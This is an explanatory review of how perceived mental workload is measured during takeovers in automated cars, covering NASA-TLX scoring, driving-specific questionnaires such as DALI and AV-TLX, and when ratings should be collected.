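# Perceived mental workload in automated-driving takeovers: how it is measured and which situational and personal factors predict it

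## What a takeover asks of the driver and what mental workload means

Perceived mental workload is how demanding a person says a task was. Human factors researchers developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, largely for pilots of automated aircraft, and have since applied it to takeovers in automated cars. A takeover is the few seconds in which a car that has been driving itself returns control to the driver. The driver may have been reading or texting, and now has to put down the book or phone, work out what is happening on the road and drive. Researchers then ask how demanding the takeover was, usually with a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, and look for features of the situation and the driver that are associated with high ratings.

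### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Takeover research mostly concerns the step from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives without supervision in set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. BMW Group told customers in its 2023 announcement, *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, that they could take their hands off the wheel and turn their attention away from the road for a time. Anything the driver does instead of driving is called a non-driving task.

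Few buyers could order a car with Level 3 automation in late 2026. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2021, and Nevada and California followed in 2023, but the new S-Class and revised EQS come without it (快科技, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026). BMW planned to end its system with the 7 Series facelift in April (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). Volkswagen has a permit for road tests in Hefei, China, and aims to begin deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). General Motors will start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026).

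### One takeover, step by step

A driver may have to take over when a car has broken down in the lane ahead, an example used in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024). Suppose the automated car is travelling at 120 km/h (33 metres per second) on a motorway while its driver is texting. Its sensors detect the stationary car, but the system cannot handle the situation alone. The system issues a takeover request, typically a sound with a visual message, and may begin to slow the car.

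From that moment the driver has a time budget, which is the time until the car would reach the obstacle if it kept its speed and lane. Researchers often set this to 7 seconds, which at this speed puts the broken-down car about 233 metres away when the request sounds.

The driver breaks off the message, looks up, and moves their hands back to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), cites two experiments in which these movements took about the same time in very different situations, perhaps because they are close to reflexes. The time needed to understand the situation varies more. The driver has to find the stopped car, check whether the next lane is free, and choose between braking and changing lanes. Liang and colleagues define the takeover time as ending with the first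 conscious input, which researchers usually detect as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% down.

In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues with this speed and time budget, drivers reached that point after 2.89 seconds on average. By then the car has travelled 96 metres, which leaves 137 metres and a little over four seconds for the manoeuvre itself. Afterwards the driver still has to steady the car's speed and its position in the new lane.

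In one meta-analysis cited by Liang and colleagues, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The range is wide partly because researchers define taking over differently. In Ansar and Farooq's experiment, drivers took control by pulling a trigger behind the steering wheel, on average 2.63 seconds after the request, and a driver can do that before understanding much about the situation. Because these drivers also knew the request was coming, Ansar and Farooq multiplied their average by 1.35, a correction from road-design practice, to estimate 3.55 seconds for a driver taken by surprise.

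Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. When Gold and colleagues cut the time budget to 5 seconds, the average takeover time fell from 2.89 to 2.10 seconds. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, the average rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget, but did not rise further with longer budgets. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how hurried the driver felt.

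BMW's system could drive the car at up to 60 km/h, and Drive Pilot in Germany could do so at up to 95 km/h after an upgrade that S&P Global (2026) mentions. Six of the ten time-budget experiments for which Liang and colleagues give a speed used speeds above 95 km/h. Most of what researchers know about takeovers therefore concerns automated driving at higher speeds than either system allowed.

### Mandatory and discretionary takeovers

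The broken-down car leads to a mandatory takeover, which the system requests because it has reached a limit. In a discretionary takeover, the driver takes control without a request, for example for comfort or because they prefer to drive. Without a request, there is no starting point for a time budget or reaction time, but a researcher can still measure how steadily the person drives afterwards and ask them how demanding the takeover was.

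Ansar and Farooq did both in a virtual-reality simulator, with 104 participants and 304 takeovers. One group made only mandatory takeovers, another only discretionary ones, and a third a mixture. Mandatory takeovers were rougher in the four seconds after the driver took control. An index of fluctuation in acceleration averaged 1.45, against 0.84 for drivers' first discretionary takeover, and an index of sideways instability averaged 0.17 against 0.10. Some of this gap comes from the task itself, because a driver who has to get round an obstacle must swerve or brake, which is not necessary when a driver takes over by choice.

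The workload ratings differed far less between takeover types than the driving data did. In the mixed group, ratings were slightly lower for discretionary takeovers. The two single-type groups had almost identical medians, though the discretionary ratings were more spread out.

### Demand, capacity and workload

Such mismatches are common, because people use "workload" for at least four things that can move separately:

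- **Task demand** is what the situation requires: the closing speed, the traffic in the next lane, the seconds available. It is the same whoever sits in the car.
- **Perceived workload** is the driver's own judgement of how demanding the takeover was.
- **Bodily response** includes changes in heart rhythm and pupil size.
- **Performance** is what the driver achieved: how soon, how smoothly, and whether the car hit anything.

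In their survey of the field, *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) make a related distinction between the complexity of a task and its difficulty, which depends on how the person perceives it. The international standard ISO 10075-1 uses different terms for the split. "Mental stress" means everything outside a person that acts on the mind, without implying harm, and "mental strain" means the immediate effect on that person.

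Most researchers treat workload as a relation between the demands of a task (*D*) and a person's capacity to meet them (*C*). Some use the difference *C* − *D*, which is the driver's spare capacity, and others use a ratio such as *D*/*C*. The choice can change which of two drivers counts as more heavily loaded. Suppose an alert driver with a capacity of 100 faces a demand of 60, and a drowsy driver with a capacity of 50 faces a demand of 20. The drowsy driver is more heavily loaded by the difference, with less capacity to spare (30 against 40), but the alert driver is more heavily loaded by the ratio (0.6 against 0.4). These numbers are only illustrative, because real studies have no common unit for demand and capacity. Longo and colleagues add that most of these formulas treat demand as a portion of capacity and so leave out the case where demand exceeds capacity, which is the case that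 most worries takeover researchers.

Another definition of workload, from the psychologist Christopher Wickens, is the time a task requires divided by the time available. This suits takeovers well because the time budget is the time available. Shortening it from 7 seconds to 5 raises the ratio by 40% if the required time stays the same. But researchers don't observe the required time. Gold and colleagues' drivers used 41% of the longer budget and 42% of the shorter one before they acted, so they sped up when they had less time. Response times can't show how much extra effort that took.

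Capacity also explains why the same takeover can load two drivers differently. Longo and colleagues point to skill, past experience and age, and *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, a 2026 paper on control-room work, adds personality, ways of coping and belief in one's own ability. A practised driver may see a stopped car and a free lane and recognise a routine overtaking manoeuvre, while a novice has to work out each step. Fatigue and drowsiness also temporarily reduce a driver's capacity.

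The type of non-driving task also matters. According to Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several limited pools of attention, and two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. Listening to directions while driving is easier than reading them, because reading and driving both need the eyes. Similarly, a driver who was texting has to return their eyes and hands to driving before responding to the broken-down car, while one who was listening to the radio already has both free.

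### A real state or a summary of a scale?

Longo and colleagues collected 68 definitions of mental workload from the literature. In their critical review of workload measurement in human–computer interaction, *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) sort such definitions by whether they describe the load coming in, the effort a person makes, the resulting performance, or some interaction of these. Two drivers who meet the same stopped car under the same conditions have the same workload by definition if workload is the load coming in, but their workloads can differ if it is effort.

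Researchers disagree about whether mental workload exists apart from its measurements. Some consider it a hypothetical construct, the psychological term for a real state that nobody can observe directly, which is how many people think of intelligence or creativity. Others treat it as an intervening variable, a convenient name for a pattern in the data. Babaei and colleagues use hunger as an example. The word can be shorthand for the link between how long someone has gone without food and how much that person then eats, without implying any further inner state. On this view, workload is whatever a given scale measures, and it exists as long as the scale does.

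The disagreement matters when a study uses two instruments. Suppose heavier traffic raises drivers' questionnaire scores but doesn't change their pupil size. If workload is a hidden state that both instruments are supposed to measure, their readings should correlate strongly, and the researcher has to find out which one failed to measure it properly. If workload is a summary of a scale, there is no discrepancy to explain, because the questionnaire score and the pupil measurement are separate quantities, and it would be a mistake to convert one into the other or to pool studies that used different instruments.

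Recent researchers mostly assume that workload is a hidden state, but some evidence is hard to reconcile with that view. Babaei and colleagues cite several studies in which workload measures disagreed with one another, even though each was reliable and sensitive to changes in the task. In their own experiment, they compared the NASA-TLX with the newer Multiple Resources Questionnaire and found little sign that the two measure the same thing. They think such results support the summary view, but allow that each instrument may capture a different part of something real.

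The second possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets. Two imperfect measures of one real state would sometimes disagree, especially over an event as short as a takeover, where a pupil recording tracks the event second by second and drivers fill in the questionnaire afterward. Other researchers conclude that there are several states, because a harder task can trigger different responses in the brain and body that do not rise together. Disagreement between instruments does not show which interpretation is right, but it does mean that anyone comparing scores across instruments has to show first that the scores correlate. Comparing two takeovers on the same questionnaire is legitimate under either interpretation.

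### What a workload study is for

Longo and colleagues say the main reason to measure workload is to quantify how mentally demanding a task is and so predict how people and systems will behave. Takeover researchers often use these measurements to compare designs. In 2019, Yoon and colleagues tested seven kinds of takeover request. Among drivers who had been watching a video, takeover time averaged 1.97 seconds when the request combined light and sound and 1.95 seconds when it also included vibration, with individual drivers varying by about a second either way. The difference in speed is too small to favor either request, but drivers might rate one as more taxing.

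Ratings can also identify drivers who are close to their limit. Babaei and colleagues note that people under heavy load often keep their performance up by trying harder, so a driver may pass the broken-down car safely but with no capacity to spare. Averages hide these drivers, as well as slow ones. Takeover times are skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than the mean, and a car maker has to provide for them.

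Liang and colleagues propose that cars should set the time budget by predicting how long a driver will need and then adding a buffer. The budgets recommended in the studies they compared averaged 2.65 seconds of takeover time plus a 6-second buffer. The right size for the buffer depends on its purpose. Li and colleagues judged by collisions and found 4 seconds enough. Yin and Pan asked older people about their experience and found that they preferred a total budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. A budget that prevents crashes may still feel frantic to the driver, so researchers need to ask drivers how it felt. But a longer budget is not always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

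## Choosing and scoring a workload questionnaire

The NASA-TLX, or Task Load Index, is by far the most common workload questionnaire. Babaei and colleagues found 270 papers published from 2011 to 2020 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, in which researchers measured workload. In all but two, they used the NASA-TLX. After a takeover, the driver rates the task on six scales from 0 to 100, and the researcher can report the six ratings separately or combine them into one score. NASA distributes the questionnaire as a paper form and as an app.

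### The six scales

The NASA-TLX questionnaire came out of a three-year research programme at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) describes how the team began by asking people in many occupations which of 19 factors they counted as workload. For at least 14 of the factors, more than 60% of respondents said yes. People who answer a single question about "workload" may therefore have different things in mind.

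The team then had 247 people rate tasks on ten scales, in 16 experiments that ranged from reaction-time tests to simulated flights. Hart and Staveland used the 3,461 sets of ratings to shorten the list. They dropped fatigue and type of activity, which had little to do with overall workload, and stress, which overlapped with frustration. They merged mental and physical effort into one scale, and split task difficulty into mental and physical demand. They wanted no more than six scales so that people could complete them during real work. Babaei and colleagues object that this limit may have excluded important factors.

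The table applies the six scales to one takeover, with made-up ratings and weights.

| Scale | What the driver rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and looking the takeover required | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, turning and operating of controls it required | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 80 | 5 | 400 |
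| Performance | How well they think they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to do that well | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 330 | 15 | 990 |

A low number on the performance scale means a good result, and this reversal can confuse respondents. This driver's 40 means they thought they did fairly well.

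The three demand scales describe what the takeover required, and the other three describe how the driver responded. Adding all six together therefore mixes demand, effort and performance. A driver who tries harder and so handles the takeover better will give a higher effort rating and a lower (better) performance rating, so the total may hardly change.

### Raw and weighted scores

The raw TLX is the plain average of the six ratings. For this takeover it is 330 divided by 6, or 55.

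For the weighted TLX, the driver also compares all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the driver picked it. This driver picked temporal demand every time it came up and never picked physical demand. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the products and divides by 15, which gives 990 / 15 = 66.

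The weighted score is 11 points higher because the driver gave the most weight to the scales with the highest ratings. With other weights, the same six ratings could produce any score from about 43 to 67. The gap was smaller in real data from 711 simulator missions flown by 20 fighter pilots. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) found that those missions averaged 43.2 with the raw score and 47.0 with a weighted one. Anyone comparing two papers needs to know which scoring rule each used, but often can't find out. In a sample of 75 CHI papers, Babaei and colleagues found only 14 that named the raw version and two that named the weighted one.

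Hart and Staveland introduced weights because people define workload differently, and they hoped that a score based on each person's own priorities would vary less between people. In their early data, the standard deviation averaged 48% of the mean for a single overall rating and 39% for a weighted score. But an unweighted average of the scales also varied less than the single rating. In a 1991 analysis cited by Babaei and colleagues, Nygren attributed the reduction to averaging several ratings rather than to the weights.

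Later studies have not established whether the raw or weighted score is more sensitive. Hart's 2006 survey of 550 studies, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, included 29 that compared the two. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick".

Researchers also disagree about whether the weights should reflect a person's general view of workload or the specific task. Hart and Staveland first collected general weights before their experiments and found that they made the score little better at detecting differences between tasks. They therefore proposed asking people about the task they had just done. Hart's 2006 survey, however, describes participants choosing the weights at the start of a study, according to their personal definition of workload, so a driver's weights would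 not reflect the takeover itself.

The extra step takes little time. In Hart and Staveland's experience, people needed less than a minute for the six ratings and at most two minutes for the weights, which they give once for each type of task. However, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, found that the full version was slightly more taxing to complete than a shortened one, and attributed this more to frustration with the procedure than to the added time.

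### Why no weight can exceed one third

Each scale appears in five of the 15 pairs, so a driver can pick it at most five times. Its weight can't exceed 5/15, or one third, even if that kind of workload dominated the takeover.

Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) point out in *Weight watchers* that consistent answers make the weights even more rigid. Answers are consistent when a driver who puts temporal demand above mental demand, and mental demand above effort, also puts temporal demand above effort. Such answers always form a complete ranking, in which the driver picks the top scale five times, the next one four times, and so on down to zero. Every consistent driver therefore gives the scales the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. The top scale always counts for one third of the score, and the bottom one does not count. In the worked example, the driver could have rated physical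 demand at 0 or at 100 and the weighted score would still be 66.

Drivers who find two scales equally important can give them equal weights only if some of their pairwise choices contradict each other. The choices also don't record how strongly a driver prefers one scale to another. Suppose temporal demand accounted for half of a driver's workload and each of the other five scales for a tenth. The closest weights that pairwise choices can produce are 5 for temporal demand and 2 for each of the others. If the driver rated temporal demand 80 and the other scales 50, these weights would give a score of 60, while the true proportions would give 65. A driver with the same ratings for whom temporal demand mattered only slightly more than the rest could end up with the same weights and score.

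Virtanen and colleagues recommend two other ways to collect weights. In the Swing method, the driver gives 100 points to the most important scale and 0 to 99 to each of the others, with ties allowed. In the example just given, 100 points for temporal demand and 20 for each of the others would reproduce the true proportions. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the driver still compares pairs but rates from 1 to 9 how much more important one scale is than the other, and the researcher can check the answers for contradictions.

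They also argue that the raw score is justified only if the researcher knows beforehand that the six scales matter about equally. This is a fair point, since a plain average gives each scale the same weight. In practice, the choice may make little difference to which tasks rate as more demanding. Mansikka and Virtanen later used Swing weights to analyse the fighter missions, but concluded that weighting added little to the ranking of missions by workload.

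### Fewer scales, or just one

Data from the same missions provide some support for shortening the questionnaire. An unweighted average that left out physical demand ranked the missions almost exactly as the full raw score did, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.83 for an average of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, and 0.75 for mental demand alone. These correlations are inflated because each short version is part of the total with which Mansikka and Virtanen compared it. The data also came from only 20 pilots, in simulators that required little physical work. Their physical demand ratings averaged 14 out of 100, and a driver who grabs the wheel and swerves may well give a higher rating.

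Other researchers use a single question, the Rating Scale Mental Effort, on which people mark how much effort a task took. *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* (De Waard and Lewis-Evans, 2014) cites a 1996 study of pilots in which this scale was more sensitive than the NASA-TLX. The scale is also quick enough to repeat after every takeover in a long session.

Babaei and colleagues consider a single effort rating the wrong tool for measuring workload because perceived effort is only one of the six things the NASA-TLX covers. Such a rating can show that one takeover was harder than another, but not why. Hart and Staveland's concern applies more to single ratings of overall workload, where the same number may reflect time pressure in one task and hard decisions in another. They also found that these ratings vary widely between people, but this matters less when each driver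 rates several takeovers, because the researcher can compare ratings from the same driver.

### Questionnaires written for driving

Pauzié introduced the Driving Activity Load Index (DALI) in 2008 as an adaptation of the NASA-TLX. Its six scales are effort of attention, visual demand, auditory demand, temporal demand, interference and situational stress, and the score is their unweighted average. The separate visual and auditory scales are useful when drivers have been texting or listening to the radio, or when researchers compare takeover requests given by light and by sound. But DALI has no scale for physical demand, and Pauzié designed it for people who control the car throughout.

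Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025) wrote a questionnaire for Level 3 cars, presented in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*. They collected factors from earlier research, sorted them with seven experts and asked nine experts to judge the draft questions. The final version has 19 items under eight headings, including safety concerns and the transparency of the car's decisions. Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Seven items concern the takeover and 13 concern automated driving. One item, on bad weather, poor light and complex roads, belongs to both groups. The other takeover items cover physical discomfort, repeated requests, resuming control without strain, having enough time, the emergency stop button and low awareness of the situation.

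To test the AV-TLX, Mosaferchi and colleagues put 25 University of Salerno students in a driving simulator for 15 minutes. The car drove itself three times while the student worked on a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet. The student then had to take over each time, with 30 seconds' warning at the first takeover, 5 seconds at the second and a minute at the third. Afterwards the students completed both the AV-TLX and the NASA-TLX.

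Mosaferchi and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the 19-item questionnaire. Alpha measures reliability by how closely the answers to different items correlate, and researchers usually accept values above 0.7. But alpha also rises with the number of items, so 19 items need an average correlation of only about 0.24 to reach 0.86. Babaei and colleagues found an alpha of 0.74 for the NASA-TLX in their experiment. Because the NASA-TLX has only six scales, this implies a somewhat higher average correlation of about 0.32.

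Total scores on the two questionnaires were moderately correlated (0.6), but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 25 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.80. Scores for physical demand and frustration correlated about as strongly as the totals, while those for temporal demand and performance had almost no correlation (0.004 and 0.001).

Mosaferchi and colleagues attribute these near-zero figures to differences in content. The NASA-TLX ratings of time pressure covered the whole drive, while the single AV-TLX item on time covers only the takeover. Performance in the AV-TLX includes how well people could concentrate on their own activities during automation. Their explanation is plausible, but the wording of the time item may also contribute. It reads "Having enough time to do take-over reduced my mental load." A driver who disagrees may have had too little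 time, or may have had plenty and found it made no difference. This ambiguity is a serious weakness for takeover research, because the time budget is one of the main things experimenters vary.

The published scoring key marks for reversal most of the items on which agreement means more load, such as the one on physical discomfort. Followed literally, it makes a high total mean low workload, which is the opposite of how Mosaferchi and colleagues interpret their own scores. For a high total to mean high workload, researchers have to reverse the items on which agreement means less load.

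Each student in the experiment filled in the AV-TLX once, after three takeovers with very different warning times. The results therefore can't show whether the questionnaire distinguishes an easy takeover from a hard one, which is the most important test for comparing takeovers.

### Converting scores between scales

On the seven takeover items, the students averaged 3.2. Mosaferchi and colleagues treat this as about 45 out of 100, which is roughly what comes from dividing by 7. But the scale starts at 1, not at 0. Dividing by 7 turns the lowest possible answer into 14 out of 100, when it should be 0. The correct conversion subtracts the minimum and divides by the range:

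(3.2 − 1) / (7 − 1) × 100 ≈ 37

The error changes the comparison with earlier work. Mosaferchi and colleagues compare their 45 with results from two simulator studies that used the NASA-TLX. In Yoon and Ji's study, drivers who had been using their phones rated the takeover at 49, so the gap appears to be 4 points but is really 12. Lu and colleagues found an average of 12.48 out of 21, which Mosaferchi and colleagues convert to 59. If that scale ran from 1 to 21, the correct figure is 57. Dividing by the maximum causes a smaller error on a longer scale because the lowest answer converts to a number closer to zero.

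The same problem arises between studies that use the NASA-TLX. Taylor, in *Tipping the Scales*, lists the lack of a standard scale design among the questionnaire's weaknesses, and Babaei and colleagues found CHI papers that used scales with 7, 10, 11 or 20 points. Even after a correct conversion to the same range, a 37 on the AV-TLX is not equivalent to a 37 on the NASA-TLX.

### Does the combined score mean anything?

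De Winter (2014) argued that mental workload is an operational concept, defined by the questionnaire that measures it, and that a score is useful if it helps to predict something. De Winter also suggested that the NASA-TLX became dominant largely because it was already popular and carried NASA's name, rather than because it had proved more valid than its rivals.

De Waard and Lewis-Evans replied that they agree about the concept, and compared it to how IQ tests measure IQ and not intelligence itself. But they think it is too simplistic to measure workload with a questionnaire alone. People usually give their ratings from memory, one rating can't show how workload rose and fell during a task, and people may put in extra effort without noticing. De Waard and Lewis-Evans therefore want researchers to also record performance and, where possible, bodily signals. They do not expect these measures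 to agree, because if they did, one would be enough.

They add that researchers who have only self-reports should compare ratings only within the same people, because the scales have no absolute reference point. This rule is stricter than necessary. If an experimenter randomly assigns drivers to two groups, people who tend to give high ratings will be spread across both, and the main drawback is that the study needs more participants. The rule matters much more when the groups are, say, older and younger drivers. Experimenters can't assign age at random, so a difference in scores may show only that the two groups use the scale differently.

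In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) conclude that both ways of combining the six scales, the raw average and the weighted one, are mathematically meaningless. They recommend analysing the scales separately. They found that researchers can usually treat each scale as an interval scale for groups of people, so that a step from 40 to 50 is as large as one from 60 to 70, but that only the order of the ratings is meaningful for an individual.

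Adding scales together can mislead even when each one is sound. Suppose a driver rates one takeover at 80 for temporal demand and 50 for frustration, and another at 60 and 65. The first has the higher sum, 130 against 125. But the questionnaire doesn't establish that a point of frustration represents as much workload as a point of temporal demand. If it represents twice as much, the second takeover has the higher total, 190 against 180. Pairwise weights don't solve this, because they come from counting the driver's choices between scales, not from comparing the sizes of the scales' units.

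Hart and Staveland themselves conceded that the ratings might not be interval data, but they defended them on practical grounds. In their validation study, the six ratings together accounted for 78 to 90% of the variation in people's single ratings of overall workload, depending on the type of task. When they made one computer task harder, the average score rose from 47 to 73. This defence is compatible with De Winter's operational view, in which an index can be useful without measuring a real quantity. But the researcher then has to show that the index predicts something, and the evidence for that is weaker.

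Babaei and colleagues tested this directly in an experiment that also compared the NASA-TLX with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire. They had 98 people type by pressing one key as groups of letters lit up in turn. The highlight moved every second for half of them and every half second for the rest. People needed 11.81 steps per character in the faster version and 5.64 in the slower one. Raw NASA-TLX scores did not reflect this change. They averaged 48 in the faster version and 52 in the slower one, a difference that could easily be chance. Scores also correlated only weakly with typing speed (−0.23) and with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (0.23).

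This result is weaker evidence against the NASA-TLX than it looks, because each person tried only one version and so had nothing to compare it with, a situation de Waard and Lewis-Evans warn about. The faster version may also not have been much harder. Multiplying the number of steps by their length gives about 5.6 seconds per character in the slow version and 5.9 in the fast one, so people typed at almost the same speed in both. The experiment does show that finding no difference in NASA-TLX scores, even with nearly 100 people, is poor evidence that two tasks were equally demanding.

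Babaei and colleagues criticise 20 of the 75 CHI papers for comparing the six scales without calculating an overall score, because Hart and Staveland chose the scales for their correlation with overall workload and never showed that each is a separate dimension of it. Bolton and colleagues instead recommend comparing the six scales without calculating an overall score. Hart also values the separate ratings, because they can help a designer find the source of a problem.

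Bolton and colleagues have the better argument when a study concerns a specific aspect of workload. A shorter time budget, for example, should raise temporal demand, but a total score could obscure that rise if the other five scales barely changed. However, testing the six scales separately raises the risk of a false positive. If the scales were independent and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26%.

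### What counts as a high score

A 2021 review by Hertzum, which Babaei and colleagues summarise, collected NASA-TLX scores from 556 papers. The scores averaged 42 and were spread evenly on either side. The driver in the worked example had an above-average raw score of 55, but this does not mean the takeover overloaded them.

An average of published scores describes the tasks that researchers happened to study, not the point at which people start to fail. To establish an overload threshold for takeovers, researchers would have to show that drivers who report scores above a certain level begin to miss hazards or lose control of the car, and that this level is the same across drivers and situations. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from a "redline" that would work across tasks. De Waard and Lewis-Evans note that there are critical levels for performance, which is another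 reason to record performance.

Averages also differ between groups for reasons that have little to do with overload. Hertzum's later review of 87 healthcare studies, *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?*, found an average score of 49 in real working conditions, with 63 for nurses and 40 for physicians. These figures can't show that the typical nurse is overloaded or that the typical physician has plenty of spare capacity, although a threshold of 60 would imply both. The average raw score was 43 for the pilots in Mansikka and Virtanen's simulated air combat and 42 for the students in Salerno, who alternated between a puzzle and a driving simulator. Presumably each group judged its task against what it was used to.

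The bottom of the scale is not well defined either. Grier reviewed 237 papers in 2015 and found overall scores from 6 to 88. In two of the samples, people who only had to wait still scored 12 and 15. Differences between scores are also hard to interpret, because a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60, and the relation between workload and ratings may be S-shaped.

### A choice for takeover studies

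For most takeover studies, the raw NASA-TLX with all six scales is the best main questionnaire. Drivers can complete it in under a minute, other takeover researchers have used it, and its temporal demand scale measures the time pressure that a takeover creates. There is too little evidence for the AV-TLX to justify using it instead. The physical demand scale is worth keeping because the Salerno students rated it at 32 on average, more than twice as high as the fighter pilots did, and dropping it would save only a few seconds. Hart also warns that a modified version needs its own validation.

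Researchers should ask drivers to rate the takeover, not the whole drive. Before collecting data, they should name the scale most relevant to the research question. In a comparison of 5-second and 7-second time budgets, this would be temporal demand, with the other scales and the raw score as supporting results. Each driver should experience both budgets, with the order varied between drivers, so that the comparison does not depend on how different people use the scale.

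Weights are worth collecting only if the researcher wants to know which demands drivers thought mattered most, and the Swing method is better for that than pairwise choices. If a session contains many takeovers, a single effort rating after each one is a reasonable substitute for the full questionnaire. DALI can help compare visual or auditory takeover requests, though it has no scale for vibration. The seven takeover items of the AV-TLX may be useful additional questions about particular features, such as an emergency stop button, but the researcher should report them separately and not average them with the NASA-TLX.

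Babaei and colleagues ask researchers to state which definition of workload they use, which version of the questionnaire, how many points its scales have, whether people answered on paper or on a screen, and whether they also weighted the scales. They also recommend publishing the anonymised answers. If these include all six ratings for every takeover, other researchers can calculate a raw score or analyse each scale separately.

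## When to ask, and how the rating form changes the answers

Drivers can't fill in a questionnaire during a takeover, so they rate their workload afterwards, summing up several seconds or many minutes in one number per scale. The timing and wording of the question determine what that number refers to. People can also give different answers when the same scale is laid out differently.

### Peak, average and accumulated workload

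In 2000, Xie and Salvendy proposed terms for workload that changes over time. *Distribution of Cognitive Load in Web Search* (Gwizdka, 2010) summarises them. Instantaneous workload is the load at one moment. Peak workload is the highest value it reaches during a period, average workload is the load per unit of time, and accumulated workload is the total up to a given point. Overall workload is the person's own impression of the whole, which is what a questionnaire records.

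The table shows made-up workload values, one every two seconds, for two ten-second takeovers. In one takeover, the driver has to get round a stopped car at short notice. In the other, the driver has plenty of notice but has to merge through dense traffic.

| Takeover | 0–2 s | 2–4 s | 4–6 s | 6–8 s | 8–10 s | Peak | Average | Accumulated (load × seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 20 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 400 |
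| Dense traffic | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 54 | 540 |

The stopped car produces the higher peak load and dense traffic the higher average load, so which takeover is more demanding depends on the measure. Average and accumulated load can also move in opposite directions. If the driver in traffic needs another ten seconds at a load of 30 to settle into the new lane, the accumulated load rises to 840 while the average falls to 42.

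People's overall impression of workload only loosely matches the average and accumulated load, which Xie and Salvendy expected it to follow. *A methodology for modeling and predicting mental workload*, a Purdue University dissertation that Salvendy supervised, reports two experiments with 60 people in which overall workload differed from instantaneous, average and accumulated workload. The dissertation's model explained 78% of the variation in how long people took but only 42% of the variation in their NASA-TLX ratings.

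This is a problem for takeover research because safety often depends on the peak. A driver who is overloaded for two seconds may miss a car in the next lane, even if the other eight seconds are calm. Researchers could add a question about the hardest moment, but they would first have to check that drivers can answer it separately from the main question.

The longer the period a rating covers, the less the takeover affects the rating. Suppose each takeover in the table comes at the end of almost five minutes of automated driving at a load of 10. The average load over the full five minutes is 11.0 with the stopped car and 11.5 with the dense traffic, so the 14-point gap between them shrinks to half a point. Drivers don't calculate averages from memory, and a frightening moment may well affect their rating more than its two seconds would affect an average, but the researcher can't know how much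 more.

Gwizdka found this kind of dilution in an experiment in which 48 people searched the web and clicked on a pop-up whenever they noticed one, with slower clicks indicating a higher load. Reaction times did not differ significantly between easy and hard searches, but they did between stages of a search, such as typing a query and looking through the results. Gwizdka also cites an experiment by Iqbal, Zheng and Bailey in which pupil size showed no effect over whole tasks but differed clearly between their parts. These results don't come from questionnaires, so they show how averaging affects a measurement but not how people remember a task.

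### After every takeover, after every block or once at the end

Hart describes the NASA-TLX as a tool for use during a task or immediately afterwards. Asking during a task can work if the task is long enough. In the *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), for example, researchers collected workload ratings three and six minutes into each ten-minute task. During a takeover, the question would add to the demands on the driver just as they are trying to regain control of the car.

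A rating straight after each takeover is the closest alternative. In *Evaluation of Electronic Formats of the NASA Task Load Index* (Trujillo, 2011), completing all six scales took 20 to 30 seconds on average, depending on the format, so rating nine takeovers would take three to four and a half minutes. The interruption is a bigger problem, since drivers have to stop, rate and then get absorbed in their non-driving task again. Repeated ratings also influence each other. Hart warns that a very different experience just before a task can change its rating, and that people fit their use of the scale to the range of tasks they meet in the experiment. A moderate takeover may therefore get a lower rating after a frightening one than after an easy one, which is a reason to vary the order between drivers.

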